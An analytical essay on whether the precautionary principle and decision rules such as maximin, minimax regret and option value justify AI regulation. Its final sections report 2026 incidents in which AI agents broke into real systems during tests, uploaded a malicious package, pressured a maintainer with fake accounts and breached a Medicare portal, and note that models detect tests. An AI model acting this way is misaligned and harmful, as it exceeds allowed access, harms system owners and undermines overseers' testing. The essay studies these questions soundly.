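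**Unreliable probabilities.** This is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions, but they in effect argue that AI meets this condition, because they think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, people can't even list all the relevant events. In *We simply do not know*, Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. But he also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. If they could do this for AI, they would have less need for Gardiner's rule.

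Too much uncertainty is also a problem for the rule. To choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, people have to know each option's worst outcome. If they don't, they can't be sure that the apparently cautious option is safer.

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction is unacceptable, but people disagree about whether caution would prevent it. Gardiner's rule assumes that the cautious option guarantees an outcome people could live with. Cowen would deny this, because he thinks the old stability is ending whatever people do.

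The most contested condition is that caution must sacrifice little. Sunstein writes that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The size of the loss depends largely on the measure. Requiring companies to report serious accidents would sacrifice little, while a ten-year halt might lead to many deaths.

Whether AI regulation meets the condition also depends on how strictly one reads it. Rawls described someone who cares "very little, if anything" for further gains. Gardiner read the condition more leniently, counting it as met for climate change because the costs of stabilizing emissions, though large, were said to be manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. By that standard, even expensive AI regulation could qualify, because almost any cost looks manageable next to extinction. On the lenient reading, it therefore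 matters more whether the danger is realistic.

**Realistic threats.** The precautionary principle applies only to realistic threats, and the dispute about AI predictions began over whether they are realistic. When California considered an AI safety law in 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill concerned nightmare scenarios "for which there is no basis in reality". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, which is some evidence that it is realistic, but it doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen.

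People can also be wrong about whether the conditions hold. Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that genetically modified crops met them, an example Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### How plausible must a harm be?

Every version of the principle needs some minimum standard of plausibility, because people can imagine endless disasters. Manson showed the problem with omitting this standard by comparing his catastrophe principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief could have such terrible consequences. Critics replied that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, Turner and Hartzell report, Manson objected that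 any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run. A rule based on mere possibility therefore supports both taking the precaution and not taking it.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named in 2007, raises a related problem for people who do use probabilities. A stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a million people if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Multiplying that chance by the number of deaths gives an expected loss of a millionth of a life, so you walk away. He then threatens to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. If you still give him a one in a trillion chance, the expected loss is now 1,000 lives, and paying $10 seems worthwhile.

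Finding a bigger threat less believable helps only if your probability falls as fast as the mugger's numbers rise, and he can always name a bigger number. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong with the reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what. Manson's catastrophe principle does even worse, because under it you would have had to pay at the first threat.

Skeptics sometimes say that warnings about AI work the same way. The comparison is fair for arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives, but not for Rabi's argument about a ten percent chance or for most published estimates. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who was relatively unworried, gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, or about one in 260. A skeptic can argue that this is far too high, but needs evidence about AI to show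 it.

An obvious solution is to ignore any danger below a certain probability, and some cutoff does seem necessary. In *We simply do not know*, Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and pays heavily to eliminate them. It might have nothing left to spend on other serious dangers, including some with a 90 percent chance of happening.

But a probability cutoff is hard to use when nobody knows the probabilities. McClelland (2026) describes this problem in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, which discusses proposals to take precautions once the chance that an AI system can suffer is high enough. Any estimate of that chance has such a large margin of error that people can't tell which side of the cutoff a system is on. Estimates of catastrophic risk have the same problem. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts'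 estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. If the cutoff were 1 percent, these experts would disagree about whether the rule applied.

Saying that precautions are due whenever people are uncertain doesn't settle when they are due. McClelland considers a similar rule, that nobody should build an AI system if it is uncertain whether the system is conscious. He objects that people can't agree on how uncertain they are, since some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't. Averaging their estimates would give a single number to compare with the cutoff, but people would then disagree about how much weight each estimate deserves.

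A more promising approach is to set a standard of evidence. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version that applies if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. The mugger fails this test because he can't explain how his magic works. Warnings about AI can at least be tested this way, since researchers can study whether AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend, whether they hide that they are doing so, and whether people can reliably shut them down.

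The principle still faces what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the standard of evidence is too low, almost every activity meets it, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. A plausible mechanism also doesn't show that a disaster is likely. The philosopher David Resnik wants people to take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, but he accepts that a plausible threat can be almost certain not to happen.

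Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the principle must apply either fully or not at all. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The economist Alan Randall adds that a precaution should require less evidence if it will itself produce evidence. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release is one such precaution.

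### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They first claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. Many environmental treaties include it, and governments have extended it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They then argue that the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about how likely that damage is.

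Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life. Under human rights law, governments must protect people from threats to their lives, not just avoid killing them. Courts have applied this duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has said that the duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and it has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must assess the danger from AI and regulate the companies that develop it.

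Their article provides much of the evidence against its own argument. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general international law, and that no international court had settled the question. At least one specialist they cite thinks the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee's endorsement also concerned the environment, so applying it to AI relies on analogy. The analogy with waste sites and reservoirs is weak too, because people already knew how those could kill.

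The Committee's case law is less helpful than it may seem. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait islanders, in which the Committee considered threats to life from sea level rise 10 to 15 years away. It found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' rights, but not their right to life.

Another weak point is the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want to require developers to fully understand the dangers of their products before selling them, but they admit that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. Human rights law binds governments, not companies, so any duty would reach AI developers only through national laws. The article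 doesn't say what those laws should contain, and a government could claim to have met its obligation with very modest rules.

The argument is more convincing as a defense of governments that choose to act. Trade rulings have let governments rely on respected minority opinions when they set health policy, and the European Union's highest court allows protective measures before it is fully clear how serious a risk is. A government that restricted dangerous AI models could cite these precedents if another country or a company challenged it.

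Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* says that the European Union has officially applied the principle to AI through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. AEI (2024), an American think tank, also says that the Act is based on precautionary principles. The Act bans some uses of AI outright, sets stricter duties for riskier systems, and requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system safely. These duties apply before anyone has been harmed, and they vary with the danger, roughly as Sunstein recommends.

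Druzin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't directly address the risk of extinction. The Act never mentions extinction, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble lists problems of human control among the dangers to consider.

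## How can one choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A regulator who agrees that AI might cause a catastrophe still has to decide which precautions are worth taking. If nobody can give her a reliable probability, she can instead ask how high the probability would have to be to justify a precaution.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, which could be billions of dollars, and a measure costing 5 units would cut its probability by a fifth. The measure might be compulsory testing of new AI models. If the probability without the measure is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × p × 1,000, or 200p. That is more than 5 whenever p is above 2.5 percent. This figure is the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a protective measure is worth its cost:

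break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

The regulator now has an easier question to answer. People who put the risk at 5 percent and people who put it at 50 percent can agree on the measure without settling which estimate is right. But the result is only as reliable as its inputs. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, the break-even probability falls to 0.25 percent. If instead the measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 10 percent.

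### A range instead of a number

Suppose the experts she consults put the probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, and she has no good reason to trust one over another. The table gives the expected loss, including the cost of the measure if she takes it.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.8 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 25 |
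| 10% | 100 | 85 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the best expected value, which here means the lowest expected loss. That rule favors going without the measure at the bottom of the range and adopting it at the top.

She could take an average over the range, but the average depends on how she spreads her belief across it. If every percentage point is equally likely, the average is 5.05 percent and the measure is worth taking. If every doubling is equally likely, which is how Jaynes would spread it, the average is about 2.15 percent and the measure isn't worth taking.

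Two other rules let her decide without settling on a probability. Under maximin, which Gardiner recommended for some cases, she compares only the worst results. The worst expected loss is 85 with the measure and 100 without it, so she takes the measure. Under minimax regret, she compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice. If she takes the measure and the true probability is 0.1 percent, she is 4.8 units worse off than without it. If she skips the measure and the true probability is 10 percent, she is 15 units worse off than with it. Her maximum regret is smaller with the measure, so she takes it under this rule too.

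The two rules can give different answers. With a range from 0.1 to 4 percent, maximin still favors the measure (37 against 40), but minimax regret favors doing without it (a maximum regret of 3 against 4.8). In a simple choice like this one, following maximin amounts to assuming that the probability is at the top of the range, and following minimax regret amounts to assuming that it is at the midpoint. She still needs probabilities under either rule, because the answer depends on where she sets the ends of the range.

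### Wald, Savage, and Gilboa and Schmeidler

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who wanted a general theory of how to act on data when the process that produced the data is unknown. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) covered solutions that minimize the average risk and solutions that minimize the maximum risk, where "risk" meant expected loss. People who count gains instead of losses call the second approach maximin.

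His use of expected loss matters for the example. If the regulator compared outcomes without weighing them by probability, the worst loss would be 1,005 with the measure and 1,000 without it, because the catastrophe could happen either way and she would also have paid for the measure. Maximin would then reject every costly precaution that only makes a disaster less likely.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose all the experts put the probability between 0.1 and 2 percent. The regulator rejects the measure because the worst-case expected loss is 20 without it and 21 with it. If one more expert then says 3 percent, those losses become 30 and 29, and she has to adopt the measure, even if the other experts are now almost certain that the probability is 0.1 percent.

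The American statistician Leonard Savage thought Wald's rule far too pessimistic when applied to plain losses. In 1951 he proposed applying it to regret, so that people wouldn't count losses they could not have avoided. His version has a different flaw, because adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the regulator could also speed up AI development, which would gain 15 units but double the risk. At a probability of 0.1 percent, this would leave her 13 units better off than if there were no risk of AI catastrophe, so the measure now falls short of the best choice by 18.8 units and doing nothing by 14. At 10 percent, speeding up has an expected loss of 185 units and a regret of 100, its maximum, so she rejects it. But the maximum regret is now 18.8 for the measure and 15 for doing nothing, so she does nothing instead of taking the measure she had preferred.

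Many everyday arguments about AI are about regret, though few people call it that. Supporters of early preparation often say that preparing too soon would do less harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that the losses from acting early are easy to miss, because nobody can count the research that people never pursued. They add that the argument for early preparation, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending. In the example, if hidden losses raised the measure's cost from 5 to 15, its maximum regret would be 14.8, against 5 for doing nothing, and the rule would favor doing nothing.

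The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave a firmer basis to the idea of judging options by their worst expected result. In their theory, a person has a set of probabilities instead of one. She calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following this rule.

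The theory explains a common preference. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in an unknown mix. They also choose the first urn when the prize is for black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each have to be less likely than half. A person who considers every mix from 40 to 60 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case, would choose the first urn both times.

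But nothing in the theory determines which probabilities belong in the set. Two regulators could read the same studies and follow the same rule, yet only one would take the measure, because her set goes up to 10 percent and the other's stops at 2 percent.

### What if the measure backfires?

So far the regulator has known that the measure cuts the risk by a fifth. Suppose now that its effect could be anything from cutting the risk by a fifth to raising it by a tenth. The risk might rise, for instance, if compulsory testing drove some developers to a country with no rules. The table shows the expected losses if the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent.

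| | Measure cuts the risk by a fifth | Measure raises the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| With the measure | 85 | 115 |
| Without the measure | 100 | 100 |

Maximin now rules out the measure, because the worst expected loss is 115 with it and 100 without it. Minimax regret gives a tie, because she ends up 15 units worse off than she could have been if she takes the measure and it backfires, or if she forgoes it and it would have worked.

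The case for caution therefore depends on knowing which way the measure works. Maximin is especially demanding, and it rules out many precautions even though people may favor it because it sounds cautious. A measure that could at worst do nothing would fail, because the worst case would be 105 with it and 100 without it. To pass, a measure would have to be certain to remove more than a twentieth of the risk.

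Expected value requires less certainty here. The regulator needs only some evidence about whether the measure raises or lowers the risk. If she is 80 percent sure that it cuts the risk by a fifth and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, the expected reduction is 14 percent. The break-even probability rises only from 2.5 to about 3.6 percent.

### The value of waiting to learn

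Some of that evidence may arrive later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who leave it wild can still develop it next year, but people who build on it can't get the wilderness back. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, now called option value, because they can still change their decision after they learn more. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes should count this benefit.

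A new example shows how large it can be. A company can release an AI system that will probably yield 10 units but has a 5 percent chance of losing 100 instead. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units on average. The company could also wait six months at a cost of 1 unit. If it learns the truth in that time, it will release a good system and scrap a bad one, which is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. If it learns nothing, it will be back at 4.5. With a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth

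9.5q + 4.5(1 − q) − 1 = 3.5 + 5q

which is more than 4.5 only if q is above 20 percent. If the company has no way of finding out, waiting simply costs it 1 unit. OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts this plainly: if the ignorance cannot be resolved, delay gains nothing. "We don't know, so let's wait" is an incomplete argument until someone explains what people will find out in the meantime, and how.

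The quality of the information also matters. Suppose the company's test catches every bad system but also rejects half of the good ones. On average, the company avoids a loss of 5 units but gives up 4.75 units by scrapping good systems. The test is therefore worth only 0.25 units, which is less than the company loses by waiting.

People sometimes have to act to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, compares full deployment, waiting, and a small trial that teaches a firm something it could not learn by watching others. Uncertainty can make either waiting or the trial the best choice. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a delay counts as an option only if the possible loss is bounded and someone will actually decide later. A trial of a dangerous AI system meets the first condition only if a failure would be small.

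A trial would also help the regulator whose measure might backfire. Suppose it adds 1 unit to her loss but shows exactly how the measure affects the risk before she commits to it. Her maximum regret would then be about 6, compared with 15 if she adopted or rejected the measure without a trial. Under maximin, she should still do nothing, because in the worst case the trial shows that the measure is useless and her expected loss is 101 instead of 100. Maximin is hard to accept as a general guide if following it means turning down such useful information to avoid losing 1 unit.

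### Which choices about AI are irreversible?

Option value favors whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, which isn't always holding back. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the argument to harm from failing to act. Their example is a lake slowly filling with nutrients from sewage. If a town builds a treatment plant early, the trout recover. If it waits too long, another species may take their place, and the trout may never return even when the water is clean. A town that builds the plant and then learns that the lake was never in danger can stop running it.

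The clearest irreversible act in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Once people have copied them, the developer can't take them back. Publishing a dangerous method is similar. A company can withdraw a model it keeps on its own computers, at least until customers depend on it or someone steals the weights. If it postpones a release, it can end the delay at any time.

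But nobody can recover the time lost to delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a well-behaved superintelligence might have saved many of them. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

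This result depends heavily on Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today. The loss of all future generations therefore has no weight in his analysis, though he says he will analyze their interests separately. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's model of delay also exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. Suppose someone wants only to maximize their chance of living to see a successful launch, and thinks an immediate launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. At the real death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk below about 9.3 percent, whereas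 at the model's rate the risk would have to fall below about 7.7 percent.

Bostrom's more useful finding concerns a case where nobody knows how dangerous the first such system is, and researchers test it repeatedly while they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and later if they don't, which beats any date fixed in advance. As he says, this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the results.

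Precautions can themselves be hard to undo. Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, including a powerful enforcement system that outlives its purpose, and continued progress in computer chips that leads to a sudden jump in AI when the pause ends. He also notes that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Regulators who repeal a rule may still not regain the trust they lost by making it.

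### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners can choose a policy without settling on one range of probabilities. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, they test policies in hundreds or thousands of imagined futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. Lempert, Steven Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the usual analysis backward. Planners start with a plan and search for the conditions that would make it fail, rather than predicting the future and then choosing a plan. Then they change the plan and test it again.

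One of their cases is a water agency in Southern California that wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. The researchers tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about rainfall, the price of imported water, the agency's own performance and other factors. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of the 200 combinations. Almost all the failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10 percent less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

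The agency didn't have to decide how likely this was. The researchers tried a version in which the agency would take the same first steps but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. Failures dropped to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water in wet years. With those additions, the plan failed in 25 cases. Even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

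The method can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. When the researchers varied that payment from none of the owners' losses to all of them, the guarantee saved money over most of the range.

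The researchers chose the cases to cover the possibilities, not to match their likelihood, so a plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases does not have a 60 percent chance of failing. Anyone who prefers the plan with the fewest failures is implicitly treating the cases as equally important. The method also requires a model of how actions lead to results, and AI regulators lack the kind of model that water planners have.

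People have begun to adapt the idea to AI anyway. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios for AI governance. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests a simpler test: write one plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. It says many proposals fail even this test. A single story can reveal a missing step, such as deciding who would enforce a rule, but it can't show that a policy is robust, since the writer can choose a future that suits the policy.

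Recent strategy papers give similar advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their action and adjust it quickly as conditions change, much as the water agency did with its five-year checks.

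### Do we know which way AI policies work?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can calculate the effects of AI policies well enough to compare them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the consequences of a policy, or of having none, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Their main example is nonproliferation, policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If superintelligent AI might escape human control, limiting the number of developers helps because governments can watch a few more easily than many. But if AI is a technology more like electricity, as they believe, the same policy gives a few companies too much power. It also leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in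 the 2000s.

This is the backfiring measure from the example, and the objection is strong against nonproliferation. It doesn't apply equally to every precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend "no regret" policies that they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They could not recommend these if nobody could tell whether any policy would help or harm. Their view that nonproliferation increases the danger also needs support, as Englander's comment implied.

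The example also made inaction look more predictable than it is by giving it a fixed expected loss of 100 at the top of the range.

### Can safety work increase the eventual harm?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make things worse even when they do exactly what they are meant to do. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so anyone who hands it to her may be turning a few broken bones into a death. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

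1. Sooner or later an AI system will fail disastrously, directly causing 10,000 deaths or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, to get others to say which premise they reject.

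The premise that failure is certain depends on how the danger changes over time. If AI has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 63 percent chance of failing within a century and will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think such a steady fall is unlikely, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and each step toward perfection is harder than the last. That is a good reason to doubt that safety will become perfect, but it doesn't make failure certain, since people might stop building more powerful systems.

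A larger weakness is that an early fall helps only if it ends the climb. Suppose an early AI disaster would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. If developers carry on after the early disaster, the total harm is 110. Letting the early one happen is better only if it has more than a 10 percent chance of preventing the later one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist will destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and they agree that one should save the village if nothing can save the others. They reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in this way, and that AI with a good safety record might attract more money and so reach the dangerous stage sooner. Both points are fair, but they make the answer depend on how people respond to small disasters and to success, which we can't learn from the climber's story.

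The argument also treats all safety measures as chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it might be right to fix handles to the rock, because the climber could also grab them on the way down. Making a model reliable enough for a company to put it in charge of more things is a lot like giving the climber chalk. A rule against building a more powerful model until the current one has passed its tests is more like keeping the climber close to the ground. The argument gives no reason to oppose such a rule, and Cappelen and colleagues say that taking their conclusion seriously could lead to a ban on some kinds of AI research.

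## Which cautious measures are justified, and when should they start?

A rule that delays a stronger AI model until the current one has passed its tests works only if someone has already written the tests and set up a body to run them. That takes years, so governments may have to start before they know whether they will need the rule. Many people would rather wait for a clear sign that dangerous AI is close.

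### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such sign will come, or at least none that everyone will recognize. He relied partly on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75 percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke within four minutes. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it within four minutes in only one of the eight groups, and in five groups nobody ever did. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in that time in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

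In another version, the other people in the room were working for the researchers and had been told to ignore the smoke. Only one student in ten reported it. The other nine kept working on the questionnaire for six minutes while the room filled with smoke, according to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

The usual explanation is that nobody wants to be the first to panic, so each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. This works even though, as Yudkowsky points out, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

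He expects many signs that AGI is approaching, but no signal that gets people to agree it is time to act. When a computer does something that seemed to require intelligence, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. Leading researchers have said what would convince them that AGI was near, such as seeing how to build it with their present tools. By the time they see that, there may be little time left to prepare.

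Crowds do better in some real emergencies. Skeptoid describes a study of videos of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, most often when the crowd was largest. But anyone can recognize a fight, whereas early signs of dangerous AI are more ambiguous, like the smoke that the students could not be sure how to interpret.

A more important difference is that the students had six minutes and no plan, whereas governments and companies have longer and can agree in advance on how to respond to particular events. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because their schools drilled them to. If so, people could also practice responding to less clear signals.

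Yudkowsky also argues that if astronomers saw aliens on their way to Earth, due in thirty years, people would start thinking about it now. Anyone who wanted to wait should be able to give a schedule of what to do and when to begin. Without one, they are probably just putting it off. It is fair to ask the same of people who say it is too early to act on AI, though that leaves open which actions should come first.

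### The demand for evidence

Others think governments should wait for evidence of harm before regulating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

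Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards, though they had not seen any harm, because even after testing they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The dispute became heated in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy, with a high standard of evidence for any policy that would commit governments heavily.

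In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies may even avoid creating evidence, since lawyers advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could cite in court.

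Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules improve understanding. They list 15 goals, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of them, while Britain and the United States each met only one, by having a government AI institute.

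Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but the demand can still be reasonable. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has evidence that strong about an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

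The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In 2025 the 17 researchers and three others made more specific proposals, and this time they disclosed several company ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about safety, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Newsom's advisers produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and California later passed a process regulation law that makes developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that governments set up reporting that generates evidence.

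Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering models practically negligible, which is believable for the largest developers. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at between $100 million and $1 billion. A company that employed 20 people to write reports, at $500,000 each per year, would spend $10 million a year, or between 1 and 10 percent of the cost of training one such model. A small company that had to hire as many people might not survive, so the rules need a threshold that exempts small companies.

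### Did the incidents of 2026 sound an alarm?

In 2026 AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models did so during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

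Almost everyone accepted that these events had happened, but people could interpret them differently. Someone could blame the Claude incidents on a faulty setup and on models that believed what the testers told them. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. This makes it less convincing that the model attacked only because it thought the target wasn't real. Newer models attacked less, but they also said more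 often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

The incidents were followed mostly by investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, CBS News reported in October. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. It is hard to know how much of this the incidents caused, since the FTC's inquiry also concerned privacy and governments had been discussing AI safety for years.

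Yudkowsky was right that people would argue about what the smoke meant. But governments began to act without settling that argument, while most of the students in his example failed to act. The incidents weren't a sign that AGI was near, because an agent can break into a badly defended system without being able to do everything people can.

The Medicare case directly supports requiring companies to report such incidents within a few days. A government that learns of a breach three months late can't protect the people affected or warn other agencies in time. The rule would have helped in this case, and the argument for it doesn't depend on anyone's views about superintelligence.

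### Halting AI or limiting who can build it

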